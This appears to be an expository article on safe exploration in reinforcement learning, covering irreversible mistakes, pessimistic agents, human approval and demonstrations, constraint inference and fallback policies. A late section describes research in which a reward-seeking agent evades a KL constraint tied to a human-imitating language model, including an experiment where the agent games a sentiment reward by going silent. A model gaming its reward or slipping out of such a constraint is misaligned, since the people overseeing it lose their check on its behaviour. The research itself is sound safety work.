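# Using human prior knowledge to license exploration an agent could not justify alone

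## Why an agent cannot justify risky exploration by itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. This works well for chess, where losing a game does no harm, but poorly for a machine that can injure a patient or wreck itself on its first bad try. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn what it needs to know without doing irreparable harm.

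One long-standing way to justify risky exploration is to use prior knowledge, meaning information about the environment or about safe conduct that does not come from the agent's own trials. People have a great deal of this knowledge, and they can share it by demonstrating a task, giving the agent a cautious routine to fall back on, identifying safe areas, forbidding an action or answering a question. Any of these can license exploration by supplying information that makes the risk of an untried action acceptable. The agent needs such a license before it takes the risk, and it cannot supply one itself.

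### A robot beside a staircase

Suppose a delivery robot is near the top of a staircase it has never used. At each time step, the robot, or agent, observes the state of its environment (its position, its battery, the parcel on its back), chooses an action (forward, back, turn left, turn right) and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the agent's aim as finding a policy that collects the most reward over the long run. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and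 action.

Regret is the gap between the reward the agent collected and the reward a reference policy would have collected over the same number of steps, T. The reference might be the best possible policy or a competent person. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, and theorists consider the algorithm successful.

To get there the agent has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn about them. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose the robot picks one of its four moves at random once in every hundred steps. Facing the stairs, it has a 0.25% chance per step of rolling over the edge, and about a 92% chance of having done so after a thousand steps there. More sophisticated methods can be worse. *Safe Exploration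 in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an algorithm called R-MAX, which gives every poorly known move a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere. A robot running R-MAX is attracted to the stairs because it has never been down them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions.

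### Heaven or Hell

Exploring more carefully is not enough to solve the robot's problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a small example called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's data tells them apart. The robot could face a similar choice between two unmarked doors, one opening on a ramp to a floor full of customers and the other on the stairs.

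Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. An agent that lands in Hell while the reference policy goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, which is close to the maximum possible. Suppose the agent chooses the left door with probability p. It has to use the same p whether Heaven is on the left or the right, since its experience up to that moment is identical in both worlds. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) if Heaven is on the left and p(T − 1) if Heaven is on the right, and the larger of these is always at least (T − 1)/2. More computing power does not change this result, because the agent can only guess which door leads to Heaven.

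Hell here means a catastrophe, an error that later good behaviour cannot make up for. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. An earlier paper from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), concludes more generally that trial and error works only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible.

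*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain in each round, for a certain reward of zero, or commit to a policy it already has, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The paper measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from situations where the policy is known to work. Suppose the agent faces T rounds, and every situation it meets lies at distance T. Two worlds are then equally consistent with everything it has seen. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other, committing loses an amount that grows in proportion to T. If the two worlds are equally likely, an agent that never commits forgoes T/2 on average, and an agent that commits even once loses, on average, an amount that also grows in proportion to T. Abstaining is safe, but it forgoes reward in the first world, and the agent cannot tell from what it has seen which world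 it is in.

### Agents that try everything

A designer can respond by requiring that the agent eventually do well in whatever world it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out the drawbacks of that requirement.

The guarantee they examine is asymptotic optimality. An agent has it, in the strong form, if in every computable environment the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value attainable from wherever the agent then stands. That last condition makes the demand modest. An agent at the bottom of the stairs with a broken axle satisfies it, since the best policy available to a broken robot also earns nothing. The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which they call "No Heaven": no course of action has a value approaching the maximum, meaning near-perfect reward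 more or less forever. Given that, for any event whatever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring the event about or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to do so. Let the event be the agent's own destruction. Then the agent ends up destroyed, or it ends up unable to destroy itself, which for a capable machine in the physical world amounts to being incapacitated. (For a chess program it does not, as they acknowledge.)

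The proof uses the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the robot takes the stairs only finitely many times and then gives up on them. There is a computable environment that matches everything the robot has seen so far, but in which one more trip down the stairs would bring maximal reward forever. The robot's guarantee covers that environment too, and a robot that gave up would not meet it there. The robot must therefore keep returning to the stairs, and to every other course of action still open to it, infinitely often. If each trip carries at least a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, its chance of surviving n trips is at most 0.99 to the power n, which goes to zero.

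One of the three authors remembers wondering as a small child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be passing up something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump to rule out that possibility.

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will come to harm, and a robot might deliver parcels for decades first. The theorem also depends on a guarantee that covers every computable environment, including absurd ones designed to reward a robot for falling a thousandth time. A designer can drop the guarantee, and on this evidence should, but the agent may then be permanently wrong about something valuable.

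### Agents that try nothing new

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that reasons correctly and still stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. With the discounting they choose, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so an agent that reasons correctly must explore early on. Suppose it tries the second action again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the reward will never come is now 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. This is sensible given its beliefs, but if the second action starts giving a reward at step 200, the agent will never find out.

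A more cautious agent stops exploring sooner. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Raising the threshold makes the agent more pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make it happen for the first time. Nobody has to define the event in advance or label it as bad.

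That generality is the result's strength and also its drawback, since "unprecedented" covers the first successful use of the ramp as well as the first fall down the stairs. Cohen and Hutter write that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty, and they add a mentor because the agent will not explore on its own. García and Fernández describe similar evidence from an earlier experiment. Gaskett used a simulated world with a cliff to test a learner that rates each action by its worst outcome, and the learner was extremely pessimistic.

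The two proofs have nearly the same structure but use opposite rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that the optimal agent must try everything by imagining a world identical to the real one until the agent does the untried thing, after which reward is perfect forever. Cohen and Hutter show that the pessimist tries nothing new by imagining a world identical to the real one until the untried thing happens, after which reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent has observed is evidence against either world. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, and the agents differ only in which imaginary world their designers forced them to take into account. The agent's own trials cannot determine how much weight each world deserves, so the weights must come from another source.

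### Where mistakes are forgivable

Even if this is right, reinforcement learning works in practice because researchers usually arrange, or assume, that there is no bad state the agent cannot escape. The usual assumption is ergodicity, which Moldovan and Abbeel describe as the agent being able to recover from any mistake eventually, because every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Researchers can also reset the agent to a starting state at the end of each episode, as a video game does. In either case, a mistake causes a limited loss, the agent learns from it, and the loss averages away over a long enough run. For example, a robot near a staircase can explore freely if there is a foam mat at the bottom and an engineer beside it.

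Theorists can get the same effect less visibly by changing what regret compares. If the reference policy is evaluated only on the states the agent reaches, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues consider this another form of the assumption that errors are recoverable. Their own definition avoids this by running the reference policy separately from the start.

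Simulators and laboratories provide real resets, and a designer who has one should use it, but problems arise once the agent leaves it. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored a reasonable amount; their robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in deployment that the laboratory never contained. Cohen and colleagues argue that an algorithm designed for well-behaved noise often fails only slightly when the noise is less regular, but one designed on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable may fail catastrophically because it doesn't account for catastrophe.

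As a partial exception, Liaw and Plaut show that their abstaining agent can learn safely without consulting a person if its situations come independently from one fixed distribution. The agent commits only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops committing where the evidence already shows harm. Under these conditions, its regret grows more slowly than T, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. But someone did part of the supervising beforehand by giving the agent three facts: abstaining is always safe, the existing policy is good in the familiar case, and rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

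### What one person's approval is worth

Suppose an untried action gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is a trap, and the prior chance of a trap is 5%. The 10 includes whatever the agent could earn later by repeating the action, so the value of learning that it is safe is already counted. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent should not try the action unless outside knowledge lowers the chance of a trap to below about 1%.

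Now a person reviews each proposal, and approves 90% of safe actions and 10% of traps. Out of 1,000 proposals, 950 are safe and 50 are traps. The person approves 855 of the safe ones and 5 of the traps, so about 0.6% of approved actions are traps. Approval gives the agent evidence about an action without anyone having to take it, and raises the action's expected value to about +4, which makes it worth taking.

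| Safe actions approved | Traps approved | Chance that an approved action is a trap | Expected value of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.58% | +4.1 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.16% | −1.7 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.04% | −0.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 5.00% | −40.5 |

With these stakes, the break-even chance of a trap is just under 1%. A reviewer who approves 20% of traps instead of 10% is still right most of the time and far better informed than the agent, but their approval no longer justifies the action. For a reviewer who approves 90% of safe actions, approval justifies the action only if they approve no more than about 17% of traps. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, this limit falls to about 1.7%, and it approaches zero as the loss grows.

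Prior knowledge can err by allowing a dangerous action (a false permission) or by forbidding a safe one (a false prohibition). A false permission does far more harm. For the reviewer in the table's top row, over 1,000 proposals, 5 false permissions lose 5,000, while 95 false prohibitions forgo only 950. But too much caution also makes a reviewer less useful. The reviewer in the third row refuses half of all safe actions without catching any more traps, so an approval is weaker evidence of safety, and the agent should no longer act on it. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the approval rate for safe actions to the approval rate for traps, so a reviewer who approves both at the same rate, as in the last row, gives the agent no information.

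The calculation also makes the arrangement look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes the agent knows the reviewer's error rates. A real agent seldom knows them, and to measure them it would need to see the reviewer approve some traps.

### The forms human knowledge takes

In 2015, well before the theorems above, García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into two branches. One changes what the agent tries to maximise, for instance by planning for the worst case, penalising risk or imposing a constraint. The other keeps the goal and changes how the agent explores, either by steering it with a measure of risk or by giving it external knowledge in the form of initial knowledge, demonstrations or advice from a teacher. They noted that many knowledge-based methods began as ways to speed up learning and turned out to suit dangerous tasks. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control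 competition, for example, started its search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers.

The field has since leaned towards constraints. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the constrained MDP the prevalent formalism of recent years. It has one or more costs alongside the reward, and the goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping each expected cost under a limit. This states well what safety requires, but it does not tell the agent which untried actions are costly. In the work that Plaut and colleagues review, the agent either knows the exact constraint from the start, or knows a fully safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Someone still has to supply that knowledge, and what they vouch for depends on the form it takes.

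A person who demonstrates a task asserts that their actions are acceptable in the situations shown. A designer who supplies a fallback policy, such as the safe prior policy in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), asserts that control can pass to it in time and that it will then keep the agent safe. An expert who specifies a safe set asserts that certain states or actions are harmless. The agent can then work outwards from them, like the rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which explores the ground around a crater while keeping a way back. An engineer who builds a shield, a mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, asserts that a model of the environment and a written safety rule are accurate enough to identify those actions. A supervisor who could veto an action but allows it asserts that they see no danger in it.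 A mentor who answers a request for help asserts only that this is what they would do in the agent's place.

The last two are easy to confuse, and Cohen and colleagues give a reason to distinguish them. They think a veto is the better tool if a supervisor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes least with an otherwise successful agent. In a complex environment, though, someone who is safe as a mentor may be unsafe as the holder of a veto. They may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too intricate and unfamiliar to occur to them, and then fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

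## Demonstrations of the task

A demonstration records the states a person met while doing the task, the actions they took and what happened next. For example, a person drives the delivery robot by remote control from the loading bay to the customers, past the top of the stairs, while the robot logs everything. The agent can use this record to learn how the environment behaves, to copy the person, or to infer which behaviour is acceptable, and a mistake by the demonstrator causes a different problem in each case.

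### Learning a task without deliberate exploration

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid algorithms that steer an agent towards whatever it understands least. They had seen the danger on their own autonomous helicopter. Its first crash came when a human pilot, exploring its limits, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. Their alternative, apprenticeship learning, is a loop:

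1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the agent records the states, actions and average total reward.
2. The agent fits a model of the environment to all the data it has so far.
3. It computes the policy that earns the most reward in that model.
4. It runs this policy on the real system. If the average reward comes close enough to the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

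The agent never tries something merely because it is unfamiliar. Abbeel and Ng prove that, given enough demonstrations and test runs, the loop has a high probability of producing a policy at most a chosen margin α worse than the teacher's. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and the length of a trial.

The proof starts with the teacher's data, which makes the model accurate about the teacher's policy. The agent prefers another policy only if the model predicts that it will do at least as well as the teacher's. If that policy then does clearly worse, the model was wrong about it, so the policy must have visited states and actions where the model was inaccurate. Each such visit supplies missing data, and the agent can make only a limited number of them before the model is accurate everywhere.

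This limits the number of disappointing rounds, but not the harm done in any of them. A model fitted to drives along a corridor might extrapolate the level floor across the stairwell, and the robot would then take the shortest route in that model, over the stairs. Abbeel and Ng assume that every trial has a fixed length and a fresh start, so their analysis counts a fall as the loss of one trial. They believe that policies aimed at reward are usually more benign than policies aimed at exploration, and report that none of the dozens they flew deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had. That experience is useful, but it comes from one machine, and the theorem does not establish that such policies are more benign.

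The polynomial can also be very large. For 10 states, 4 actions, trials of 10 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a margin of 1, the proof requires more than a trillion demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to how many a real task needs.

The teacher does not have to be good at the task. Abbeel and Ng note that a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, as are even bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the good parts of the state space. Their agent learns about the environment from the teacher, while a known reward defines success.

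### How small copying errors compound

In behaviour cloning, the agent instead copies the teacher directly by learning to predict the recorded actions from the recorded states. This gives the agent a competent starting policy that later learning can improve, but small errors in the copy can build up.

Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the states the expert visits, averaged over the T steps of a run. Until its first mistake, the copy is in states the expert would also have reached, so the chance that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in a state no one demonstrated, and every remaining step may carry a penalty of 1, for a total of at most T. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most a half and the bound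 is 250, half the worst possible total. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples in which the penalty does grow with the square of T.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the expert correct the learner in the states the learner reaches. It first trains the learner in the usual way, then runs it, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it visited, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the error rate ε applies to the states the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over a run of T steps, the learner makes Tε mistakes on average, so the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. With the same error rate and run length as before,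 uTε is 0.5 if u is 1.

At the top of the stairs, u is far more than 1, because a robot that falls on its first step loses all 500 steps, however good the driver who takes over. The bound then returns to 250. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when u grows in proportion to T, the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger corrects a robot that drifts off course, but its linear bound assumes that the robot can recover from mistakes. It also has to let a half-trained learner act to find out where it goes wrong, although the expert can choose some of the actions in early rounds. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where the learner's mistakes do no harm.

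*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that maximise the probability they assign to the expert's recorded actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the learner's runs and the expert's is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.04, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 500. So a longer task does not necessarily need more demonstrations, as long as the set of candidate policies does not grow with it.

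Copying errors are a bigger problem for robots that choose a steering angle or a force, because they cannot copy a continuous quantity exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some apparently benign tasks, the error in execution can exceed the copying error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues, based on this result, that a better training procedure alone cannot solve the problem, so it changes how people collect the data and uses policies that commit to several actions at once.

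A low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence that a robot will succeed in operation. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet. Repeated drives down one corridor do little to prepare a robot to work in ten buildings.

### Exploring around a demonstration

Robot researchers increasingly use demonstrations both to give the robot a starting policy and to limit how far later trials stray from it. Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, scales the robot's random variation to the differences between demonstrations, so the robot hardly deviates where every demonstration goes through a narrow gap in the same way. On a cable-connector task, a movement learned from demonstrations alone failed because it did not account for contact forces, but the robot learned to assemble the connector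 in about 45 further episodes on average. Padalkar also imposes explicit limits on the robot's position. These are useful because demonstrations can differ most near an obstacle. If half the demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, scaling variation to their differences would make the robot vary its path most at the pillar.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a person records the task once, keeping clear of obstacles, and marks a safe retreat point on the path and a point where the robot is in stable contact with the target. The robot then learns by trial and error while software compares its position with a section of the path, shifting that section forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 cm, the software steers it back to within 0.5 cm, but never to a point it has already passed.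 If it makes no progress for 20 steps near the target, the software moves it to the retreat point and replays the demonstrated approach. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the software stops correcting it.

They tried this on six tasks with two robot arms, then tested each learned policy 50 times with the corrections switched off. They compared the method with SERL, an existing reinforcement learning system that had 20 demonstrations and the same training time but no corrections, and with behaviour cloning trained on between 1 and 20 demonstrations, depending on the task.

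| Task | Training time (minutes) | One demonstration with corrections | SERL, 20 demonstrations | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 50/50 | 20/50 | 5/50 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 50/50 | 0/50 | 2/50 |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 | 50/50 | 0/50 | 37/50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 50/50 | 6/50 | 38/50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 50/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
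| Opening a drawer | 45 | 50/50 | 0/50 | 35/50 |

On five of the six tasks, the robot reached 50 out of 50 at least as quickly as it did under a system in which a person takes over live. One policy also improved on its demonstration, inserting the plug in 54 steps when the deliberately imperfect demonstration took 99.

Performance depended heavily on how the corrections were designed. When Liu and colleagues removed the retreat procedure but kept the steering, the robot did worse than SERL, because steering it towards the path sometimes brought it close to getting stuck. When they never switched the corrections off, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined.

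The phrase "one demonstration" also understates what people contributed. They chose the two marked points, labelled each success and limited the robot to a few centimetres of sideways movement. Objects started in the same place every time, except in one test that moved the plug by up to 3 cm. The main results are success rates and training times, which give little direct evidence about collisions or damage.

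### Inferring what is safe from several demonstrations

Demonstrations can also license behaviour that no one has demonstrated. Drivers who turn left and drivers who turn right at a junction have different goals but follow the same rules, which also apply to a car going straight on. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a method for inferring such shared rules without information about each demonstrator's goal.

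Each policy has a list of features, f, such as the expected time spent near other cars. A safety rule is a linear constraint that requires a weighted sum of the features, w·f, not to exceed a limit b. The learner is not given w or b. Suppose two demonstrated policies, with features f₁ and f₂, both satisfy the rule. A new policy chooses between them at random at the start of each trip, taking the first with probability λ. Its features are λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂, so its weighted sum is λ(w·f₁) + (1 − λ)(w·f₂), which cannot exceed b. The same argument holds for any linear rule the demonstrations satisfy, including rules no one has thought to write down. The features of all such mixtures make up the convex hull of the demonstrations, which for two features is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

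For the delivery robot, let the features be the seconds per trip spent near the stairs and near people. Three drivers demonstrate (2, 10), (10, 2) and (2, 2), and the unknown rule is that the two numbers must not add up to more than 12. The hull is the triangle with these points as its corners. It contains (6, 6), which is safe although no one demonstrated it, and excludes (7, 7), which breaks the rule. It also excludes (1, 1), even though that is safe, because the method does not assume that less of a feature is always safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set anyone could guarantee to be safe from this evidence, because for any policy outside it, some set of rules fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

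Now a careless fourth driver demonstrates (10, 10). The hull becomes a square of twice the area, and all of the added half breaks the rule. The agent is now wrongly permitted to choose (7, 7), along with many other behaviours that none of the drivers showed. More good demonstrations cannot repair this, since adding points to a hull never makes it smaller. The agent may even prefer the careless driver's policy, because a linear reward always has a maximum at a corner of the hull. If the quickest routes run close to both people and stairs, that corner will be (10, 10).

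Given safe demonstrations in grid worlds of 100 cells, the method consistently returned safe policies, while three alternatives that inferred rewards from the same demonstrations did not. At a simulated road junction, it learned from safe left and right turns and then drove straight on safely, though it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When it found no permitted policy, the car stood still before the junction. A program generated all these demonstrations, so the tests do not measure how often real drivers would break the rules. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption of safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

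The guarantee also covers only the features someone chose to record. Any policy with the right totals counts as permitted, even if it is dangerous in a way the features leave out, such as driving fast on a wet floor.

### Tests with flawed demonstrations

Several recent experiments deliberately give learners imperfect demonstrations. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), at least half the demonstrations came from a policy that had not finished training. A standard method that treats every demonstration as optimal and another that assumes most are optimal both performed poorly. The paper's own method is designed to separate good demonstrations from bad. In a second test, it separated them less accurately, and a learner given only the optimal demonstrations earned more reward in most tasks. *SynIL* (2026) also scores the quality of demonstrations automatically, because a learner copies the poor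 ones along with the good.

Random errors seem to do less damage than consistent ones. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) replaced between 1% and 50% of the actions in demonstrations of the arcade game *BeamRider* with random ones. The learner, which also explored for itself, scored about 11,500 with no noise, 8,900 with 5% and 10,700 with 50%, so its score did not fall steadily as noise increased. Random actions partly cancel out across many recordings, but a driver who always cuts the same corner teaches the robot to cut it. But these three experiments measure reward, and a learner that scores well on average may still have copied one dangerous action, an error the convex hull cannot tolerate.

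### Why a missing action is weak evidence of danger

The absence of an action from demonstrations is strong evidence of danger only if the demonstrators had a strong reason to take it. If no driver ever took the robot through a certain door, the door may be dangerous, but it may also be useless or inconvenient, or the drivers may never have thought of using it. Suppose an action has a 5% prior chance of being a trap, and demonstrators would never take a trap. If they would take the action 10% of the time when it is safe, its absence from one demonstration raises the chance of a trap only to 5.5%. If it is so useful that they would take it 99% of the time when safe, its absence raises the chance to 84%.

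Inferring prohibitions therefore requires knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a known reward and look for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate routes that score better on the demonstrator's objective than the route taken, and infer that each must be unsafe somewhere. They show that safe demonstrations can reveal only part of a constraint.

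According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), if an alternative sequence of actions, followed by the best permissible continuation, would have earned more than the expert's, at least one of those actions must break a constraint. Otherwise an optimal expert would have chosen the alternative. If the expert merely overlooked a shortcut, the agent will wrongly avoid it. The method also can't identify a dangerous route that would have earned less than the expert's, so the agent may have no warning when a new task makes that route attractive.

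Zhang and colleagues use a learned model to generate such alternatives, so no one has to act unsafely to provide data. In four simulated mazes, robots using the inferred constraints spent 4% to 9% of the time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for an earlier method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. A planner that knew the true constraints still spent up to 6% of the time in forbidden areas because it clipped corners.

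A learner can also ask for the demonstrations it lacks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose the start and end points of each new demonstration. With a seven-jointed robot arm, this produced fewer false permissions and fewer false prohibitions than choosing the points at random.

### Staying close to an imitated person

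Designers can also let an agent seek reward on the condition that it does not behave too differently from a model that imitates a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning, with a model that predicts human text as the imitation. They argue that this constraint can fail in novel situations, even if the person would have behaved perfectly.

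The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a behaviour's probability under the agent and its probability under the imitation, averaged over the agent's behaviour. With a budget of 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), the agent can do something in every run that the imitation would do in about one run in 22,000. Anything with zero probability under the imitation stays forbidden. But a careful imitation assigns zero probability to very little, because it is based on limited evidence about how the person would act in new circumstances.

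The proof considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable model of the person, halving a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then acts to maximize reward. If the twin's program is 14 bits longer, it has about 1/16,000 of the original's weight. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because the two make the same predictions until then. Afterwards the agent can act like the twin indefinitely while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 9.7 nats. The imitator has to consider that the person might turn bad after a novel event, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had to consider that the world might turn bad after the first one.

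More demonstrations barely help. They raise the penalty for switching by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral also served as the imitation. When limited to 20 nats of divergence from it over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral. Once the agent had gone silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time. With a limit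 of 10 nats, the agent moved only partly towards silence, but the judge still preferred the original 85% of the time.

A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They also did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, though the theorem's relevance partly depends on it. The experiment does show an agent using one small departure from imitation to reach behaviour that few human teachers would display.

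Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitation. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give a robot's three options these probabilities:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Take the stairs | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

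The lowest values add up to 0.79, so the imitation asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.21. If the set contains the true model of the person, staying close to this imitation keeps the agent at least as close to the person. In that case, the imitation gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, and no finite budget allows the agent to take it.

The agent may have to stop and wait for an answer, and may never learn methods much better than a person's. The ideal version is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest approximating it with a collection of trained models. Where a catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant way the person might behave.

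## A safe policy to fall back on

An agent that asks for help has to wait for an answer, but a fallback policy gives it something safe to do immediately. For the delivery robot, this could be a routine that drives slowly along the middle of the corridor, well clear of edges. The routine delivers few parcels, but having it lets the robot try a faster route as long as the robot can still switch to the routine in time. Whether it can is hard to judge on a floor the robot does not yet understand.

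### A budget for harm

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained MDP, in which the designer sets a budget, d, that limits the expected cost over a whole run. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for every bump into a wall. Most versions discount future rewards and costs by multiplying those that occur after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Because reward and cost are counted separately, the robot cannot make up for collisions with extra deliveries. In safe exploration, the budget applies to every policy the agent runs while learning, as well as to the final one.

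The budget limits the average cost, so a policy with a budget of 10 can incur no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a version suited to catastrophes. Entering an unsafe state incurs a cost of 1, and the agent can never leave that state or earn more reward. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a catastrophe, and the budget is the highest probability the designer will accept.

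### Why someone has to supply the policy

An agent may be unable to find a safe policy by itself. If it accepts only policies that stay within the budget under the worst plausible model, it may find none early in learning, as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. If the agent's only information about failure is a signal that it has just failed, it must fail a few times to learn anything, according to *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020).

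*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn without violating its safety constraint if it already knows a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. This holds with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. In earlier methods, both regret and total constraint violation grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes; here, regret still grows at about that rate. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the paper guarantees only that total violation stays below a fixed limit, which may be acceptable for wear on a gearbox but not for falls down a staircase.

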